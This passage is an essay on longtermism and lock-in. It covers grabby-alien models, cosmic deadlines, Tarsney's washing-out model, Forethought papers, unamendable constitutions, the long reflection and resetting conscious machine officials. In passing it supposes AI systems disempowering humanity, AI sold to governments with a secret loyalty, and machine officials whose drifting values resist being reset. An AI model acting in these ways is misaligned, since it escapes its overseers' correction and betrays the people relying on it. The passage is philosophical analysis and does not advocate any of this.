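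Hanson and colleagues' model has three main inputs: the number of difficult steps in the evolution of intelligent life, how often loud civilizations appear, and how fast they expand. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. If our descendants became loud too, they would meet another loud civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none now because they expand nearly as fast as the light that would reveal them.

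The estimate treats the date of our own appearance as typical of loud civilizations. If small, long-lived stars can't support intelligent life, humans may not be early, and the argument for loud aliens becomes much weaker. Tristan Cook (2022) rebuilt the model with a wide range of inputs and several rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist. The choice of rule strongly affected how many civilizations he expected, and so the chance of meeting one. In any case, a society that aimed to last only a million years would probably end long before any contact.

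Meeting a stronger alien civilization could end a locked-in order, but the two orders could also persist side by side. If both civilizations had reached technological maturity, the older one would have more territory but no better weapons, and most of that territory would be too far away to help at the border. If defenders had the advantage over attackers, the border might stay where the two met.

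The settlers might also have a long time to prepare for meeting another civilization. If two civilizations a billion light-years apart expanded towards each other at half the speed of light, they would meet after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. Settlers at the frontier would see the first signs of the others about 330 million years before the meeting. If both expanded at 99% of the speed of light and also met after a billion years, the warning would be about five million years. Finnveden and colleagues would count a billion years of fixed values as lock-in, even if aliens ended it.

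### The last deadlines

| Event | Time from now | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Complex life on Earth ends | 1–2 billion years | Falling carbon dioxide could kill many plants sooner, and a sunshade could delay the end |
| The Sun consumes the Earth | 7–8 billion years | The Sun will lose mass as it swells, so the Earth might drift outwards and escape |
| Groups of galaxies lose contact with one another | About 150 billion years | Space might not go on expanding as expected |
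| The last ordinary stars burn out | About 100 trillion years | Collisions between failed stars could light a few new ones |
| Usable energy runs out | From 100 trillion to perhaps 10^100 years | It depends on how slowly a society uses its fuel and whether matter itself decays |

Groups of galaxies will lose contact because the expansion of space is speeding up. The Milky Way and Andromeda will stay together, but light leaving other groups will eventually be unable to reach them. Colonies in different groups could then no longer settle disputes or send each other new laws. They also couldn't harm one another, so the nightwatchman article suggests that the machines might then switch themselves off. However, this would leave nobody to prevent suffering inside each group.

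How long energy lasts depends much more on how fast a society uses it. Fusing all the hydrogen in a star like the Sun would release roughly 10^45 joules. A society that could store that hydrogen and used only 18 trillion watts, as humanity does now, would have enough for about 2 × 10^24 years, billions of times longer than the stars will shine. If it used energy as fast as the Sun gives it off, the same fuel would last about 100 billion years.

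Unexpected physics could also end a society. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Big Rip, in which the expansion of space would tear everything apart, though standard cosmology doesn't predict it. For an even chance of lasting a trillion years, a society's risk from all causes would have to average about 7 in 10 trillion per year. Scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years, so they can't confirm that physical risks are that low.

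## What lasting institutions mean for the long-term future

If an institution could last for millions of years, the people who wrote its rules might affect more lives than anyone before them. That matters only if somebody can predict such distant effects, which many people doubt. Even if people could make good rules permanent, it may be unwise to try.

Seth Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sorted the possible courses of civilization into four classes:

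- **Status quo:** civilization stays much as it is now.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it great harm, and it may or may not recover.
- **Technological transformation:** radical inventions put it on a very different course.
- **Astronomical:** it spreads beyond the Earth.

Baum and colleagues concluded that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because the Sun will eventually end it. A machine-run society would belong to their "technological transformation" class, and to their "astronomical" class if it settled space. But a tyranny and a free republic could both fit either class, so these categories don't capture how good a future is. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) come closer to doing so in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. They ask whether AI will change the chances of a global catastrophe, human extinction or lock-in, or cause some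 other "trajectory change", meaning a lasting difference in how good the world is, such as the end of all disease.

### Whether effects wash out

According to the washing-out objection, the effects of nearly everything people do fade until they make no predictable difference. MacAskill's Forethought essay on path-dependence is mainly a reply to this view. Supporters of the objection often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should try to keep humanity alive and leave the quality of the future to later generations.

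An institution can last longer than the influence of the people who established it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and they still have it. If the campaign for women's suffrage had failed, parliament would almost certainly have passed the same law within a few decades, as other democracies did. The campaigners' influence on who could vote therefore lasted only those few decades.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney put this idea into a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose an action raises the probability of some good state of the world by *p*, and that state is worth *v* more per year than the alternative. Each year there is a chance *r* that some event makes the action irrelevant, either by destroying the good state or by bringing it about anyway. If *r* is constant, the expected benefit is

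p × v / r

For example, a campaign might raise by one percentage point the chance that a new world constitution bans torture, and the ban might do one unit of good a year. If *r* is 1% a year, the influence lasts a century on average, and the campaign is worth 0.01 × 1 / 0.01, or one unit. If *r* is one in a million, it is worth 10,000 units. If the same money could do 50 units of good for people alive now, the campaign would be the better choice only at the lower rate.

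Tarsney applied the model mainly to preventing extinction. He also considered a civilization that spreads through space in all directions, so that its resources grow with the cube of time. The benefit is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing *r* by 10 multiplies the benefit by 10,000.

Nobody knows *r*, however. Someone might be 99% sure that it is 1% a year and give the lower rate only a 1% chance. The campaign's expected value is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101 units, which is still more than the 50 units. But 99% of that value comes from a rate this person thinks is very unlikely. Tarsney concluded that the case for focusing on the far future may require either debatable claims about the world or a willingness to base decisions on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

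### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill accepts that most influence has faded so far, but he expects the rate of fading (Tarsney's *r*) to fall sharply once AGI can enforce a constitution and rulers no longer die. He also thinks extinction is less of an exception to this fading than it looks, since another species or aliens would probably replace humans. Someone who expected those civilizations to be as good as ours should value preventing human extinction at perhaps a quarter of what they otherwise would.

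Many people who accept the washing-out objection also want to prevent an AI takeover, and MacAskill thinks this is inconsistent. Machines that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilization. Anyone who thinks that preventing this would improve the far future must think the machines' civilization would be worse than a human one, and so must accept that an event this century can predictably change how good the far future is. They would need a special reason to deny that a world dictatorship could also do this.

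A skeptic could answer that human futures resemble one another much more than they resemble any machine future. MacAskill replies that human futures probably vary enormously in value too. The skeptic could instead stop claiming that preventing a takeover helps the far future. That position would be consistent, but few people who worry about AI would want to adopt it.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the variance is 2,500. The expected variance would fall by a third if events this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changed nothing. It would also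 fall by a third if events were certain to move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%, so his estimate doesn't require a permanent regime.

MacAskill presents the figure as his own view, not the result of a calculation. He supports it with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks that AGI will more likely than not lead to explosive growth, that one country or alliance will probably pull far ahead of the others, and that powerful people will try to entrench themselves, as they often have before.

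The least tested part of the argument is whether such attempts would succeed. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, there is a 70% chance that somebody tries to settle the outcome. The expected variance would fall by 32%, close to MacAskill's figure, if half of such attempts worked, but by only 6% if a tenth did.

### Whether anyone can steer the outcome

Uncertainty about the future could also fall because people discover that the outcome was already settled. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates this with a city council vote. A lobbyist might give a bill even odds of passing because the members are undecided, or because the mayor has already decided how the council will vote and the lobbyist doesn't know the decision. Lobbying the members has a good chance of changing the result in the first case but would achieve little in the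 second.

Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the article, applies this to flourishing, by which he means reaching a mostly great future, given that civilization survives. The model, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested, gives the expected effect of a small amount of effort as

α × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)]

where *p* is the true chance of flourishing, *m* is our average estimate of it, and Var(p) is the variance of our estimates. α measures how strongly effort shifts the odds. The same effort has most effect when the true chance is near 50% and very little when it is near 0 or 100%.

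Forethought's summary of the article uses the example of a 10% chance of flourishing. If we know the chance is 10%, the part in brackets is 0.09. If instead we are 90% sure that flourishing is impossible and 10% sure that it is guaranteed, our average estimate is still 10%, but the part in brackets is zero. Moorhouse's estimates fall between these extremes and reduce the expected effect of working on flourishing by about 60%.

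The same correction applies to work on survival, but Moorhouse thinks it is smaller there because people have more evidence. Nuclear near misses, for instance, suggest that survival isn't guaranteed. After the correction, work on survival therefore looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before. He cautions that a factor of two feels like a small change when everyone is so uncertain.

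A factor of two may matter less than the room for improvement. In another Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilization should expect less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it only to 10%, whereas guaranteeing the best future for any civilization that survived would raise it to 80%, though nobody knows how to do either.

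Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, criticizes a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok: people who want to do the most good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the choices are worth

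- without the world government: 99% × 100 = 99
- with it: 100% × 95 = 95

Maxipok favors the world government, although it is the worse choice.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many good enough civilizations would approach the best course over time. This may happen because very rich people run out of selfish uses for their wealth, so even those who care only a little about doing good could eventually spend most of it that way. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no such limit, since people who each want to be the richest can compete forever. People might also spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their god. A dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.

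MacAskill and Assadi doubt that value has a limit low enough to make a decent future close to the best, as one defense of Maxipok would require. They admit that, by ordinary intuition, no future better than a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. They add that groups with different values could divide up the universe and put only some of it to good use.

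A defender of Maxipok could answer that many permanent regimes would be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. That seems right for a world tyranny, and both sides would agree on preventing one. But a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, and it could still matter more than a small change in the risk of extinction.

### When a rule should be permanent

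Good people have tried to make terrible rules permanent. Early in 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped it would prevent a civil war. The war began before enough states had ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery. If the amendment had been ratified and machines had enforced it, people would have had to defeat those machines to abolish slavery.

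Even a rule with no moral mistakes can prevent people from learning. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections. A dictator who never died could avoid hearing any. Permanent rule by one person would also prevent groups with different moral views from making deals that benefit them all. The ruler would probably be morally worse than the average person, and MacAskill gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

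The strongest reason for making some rules permanent is that breaking them can also be irreversible. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote met the constitution's two-thirds requirement for amendments, although police had arrested many of the deputies who would have opposed it. Germany's postwar constitution therefore forbids any amendment that abolishes the principles of human dignity or democracy. Similarly, if terrorists could create a disease that killed everyone, a ban on it would have to hold every year, because a single lapse could leave nobody alive to restore it.

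Whether to make a rule unamendable depends on how easily people could correct a mistake. Suppose a majority has a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly repealing a good rule, and after a repeal there is a 1% chance each year that a majority restores it. In the long run, the good rule is in force 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, of the time. If majorities would correct the founders' mistakes at the same rate, the founders should make the rule unamendable only if they are more than 91% sure it is right. If corrections took 20 years on average instead of 100, the founders would need to be more than 98% sure.

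If voters abolished elections and machines enforced the result, the repeal could never be reversed. A rule like that would eventually be lost for good if it stayed open to amendment, so even moderate confidence in the rule would justify protecting it from repeal. This supports making very few rules permanent, mainly those that keep correction possible. Tax rates and family law wouldn't qualify, however sure of them the founders were.

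### A constitution with one unamendable clause

Imagine a machine-run republic whose citizens can change anything in its constitution by a two-thirds vote, except Article 1: "The people shall choose their government in free elections at least every five years." Machines enforce the constitution. Sooner or later, they will face cases like these:

- A deadly epidemic breaks out in an election year, and doctors want to postpone the vote by 12 months.
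- Ninety percent of voters want a council of machines to control the budget permanently, so elected governments would have little left to decide.
- A popular party promises to abolish elections, and parliament wants to ban it.

Article 1 rules out a postponement beyond five years, even if thousands of people will die as a result. It is much less clear whether elections are still free if the voters can't choose a party, or if the winners can't choose a budget.

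A human court could decide, but judges can stretch or cancel even an unamendable clause. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade amending that limit. In 2015 the country's supreme court set the limit aside, and two years later the president won a second term. Judges can also impose limits that the text doesn't contain. In 1973 India's supreme court ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament couldn't alter the constitution's "basic structure".

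The republic could instead consult a stored copy of the machine that the founders had trained to interpret its rules. A president couldn't appoint friendlier judges, but citizens couldn't overrule the machine's mistakes, even if they all agreed. Leaving interpretation to the voters would also fail, because a majority that wanted to end elections could declare that an election with one candidate was free.

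The founders might do better to limit the machines to obvious violations, such as six years without an election, and let a human court settle the rest. The machines would then have less power to impose a mistaken interpretation. But a clever president could hold an election every five years and jail her opponents in between. To prevent this too, the founders would have to protect free speech, honest vote counting and rival parties. They would also have to stop a two-thirds majority from repealing the rule that makes Article 1 unamendable and then Article 1 itself.

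Keeping a society open requires some lock-in, as MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" implies, and the set of permanent rules tends to grow. These rules could also block improvements. For example, after 10,000 years everyone might prefer to choose governments by lot, but a permanent rule requiring elections would forbid it.

A very slow procedure would be a reasonable compromise. Suppose changing Article 1 required four-fifths majorities in three votes held 30 years apart. If a dangerous movement had a 10% chance of winning any one vote, and the votes were independent, it would have a 0.1% chance of winning all three. But the votes might not be independent if AI systems kept public opinion from changing for the 60 years between the first and last votes.

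### Procedures that leave the outcome open

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead wouldn't govern the living. James Madison objected that a country might be left without a government if people couldn't agree on a new one. This would be especially dangerous in a machine-run society, since the army might have no valid orders on the day the constitution expired. Keeping the old rules in force until somebody replaced them would remove that danger, but whoever benefited from those rules could then keep them just by preventing agreement on new ones.

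An expiry date ends a law only if the people who could renew it choose not to. In 1798 the US Congress made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, under a law that would expire in March 1801. By then the president's party had lost power, and Congress did not renew the law. Egypt's state of emergency also needed regular renewal, but governments kept renewing it from 1981 to 2012. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that treaties about the rights of digital beings and the resources of space should need regular reauthorization. As Egypt's case shows, those who benefit from a measure can keep renewing it, so renewing these treaties should require the consent of people who don't benefit from them.

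Dividing power is another protection. MacAskill told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that the members of a coalition are unlikely to all do so. If each of four countries had a 20% chance, and their risks were independent, the chance of all four becoming authoritarian would be 0.16%. Shared AI systems could make that chance much higher, for example if one company sold all four governments machines with the same secret loyalty.

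MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future but has not decided what that future should be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at one ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which he says settled on a process that allows for experiments and did not fix a particular outcome.

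Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes reaching this state through short steps. The country that led in AI could pause AI development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention, which might adopt a constitution for only a year. This is the same process as lock-in escape velocity, used for a better purpose. One month is easier to agree to than 100 years, but a government that wanted to keep power could use the same reasons to ask for one extension after another.

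### How long to reflect

The best-known version of the idea is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill promoted. After reducing existential risk to an acceptable level, humanity would spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists proposed lengths from centuries to a million years. Ord didn't specify the arrangements in detail in *The Precipice*, and *For A Deep Reflection* reports that he never intended the idea as an exact proposal.

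One objection in the EA Forum's entry is that humanity can't postpone the big decisions until it is safe, because becoming safe requires big decisions about world government, space and the enhancement of human minds. Small choices can also add up to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would need far more control over ordinary life than it would need to prevent a nuclear war.

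A long reflection would also have to be a very stable institution. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse or takeover of about 1 in 95,000, roughly 400 times lower than that of Arbesman's ancient empires. If the reflection took only a year, it could have a 10% risk that year and still have the same chance of finishing.

AI might greatly shorten the long reflection. In "How long is the long reflection?" (2026), an article in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges notes that in 2018 MacAskill spoke of perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges's impression is that by 2026, people in the field took seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, since machines could do centuries of thinking in that time.

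Torges thinks this confuses learning with "becoming", his term for changing what one values. Machines can speed up learning enormously, because there are facts to find and people can check whether the machines were right. Suppose a machine simulates a man's next thousand years and reports that he will give up his wish for revenge. The man still wants revenge, because hearing about a change isn't the same as going through it. Different simulations might also give different answers, and somebody would have to choose among them.

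The man could obey his simulated future self. But Torges expects that self to seem extremely alien after thousands of years of reflection, and the man would have to live in its world with his present values. Torges concludes that people can choose how long to reflect, but they can finish in months only by handing most of the reflection to machines. Even if there are moral truths, people who learned them might not want to act on them.

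Torges's distinction seems right, but becoming may not always take a human lifetime. A good conversation with a friend can end a feud in an evening, and Torges accepts that machines could act as mentors or coaches. The distinction also weakens the case for two shortcuts in a machine-run society. If a government revives its founders' minds to decide hard cases, it prevents the founders' values from changing. If it obeys a forecast of its citizens' future values, the citizens skip the experience that would have changed them.

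### The minds that would do the governing

If governing machines are conscious, the resets that keep their goals from drifting might do enormous harm. A government that reset a million officials every night for a million years would perform 365 trillion resets, more than 3,000 for every human ever born. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reset is as bad as a death, the expected harm would equal more than 36 billion deaths.

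A reset may not be much like a death, though. Some sedatives leave a patient with no memory of an afternoon, and nobody thinks the patient died. For a machine, losing a day of routine work might be equally harmless. A machine judge who had spent ten years making friends and changing her mind would lose far more. Yet she is the one a cautious government would most want to reset, because her values have had the most time to drift.

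Her agreement ten years earlier wouldn't settle the matter. A reset is meant to undo changes of mind, and she may have changed her mind about being reset. Builders could design minds that never object, but the consent of those minds would show only that the design had worked.

A government could reduce the harm by storing the later version of a mind instead of erasing it. The archive would need little space if it kept only what had changed since the last reset. A later society could then revive the stored minds if it decided they had a right to live. The government could also use machines without experiences wherever possible, but nobody knows how to identify them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, points out that protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, a hard philosophical problem.

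MacAskill and Assadi list decisions about the legal rights of digital beings among those that could soon become permanent. If machine officials had a right not to be reset, they could keep whatever values they had developed, which might make a constitution much less stable. An unamendable rule that machines have no rights would make resets legal forever, even if later research showed that the machines suffer. Since people know so little about machine consciousness today, they have better reason to put an expiry date on rules about it than on almost any others.
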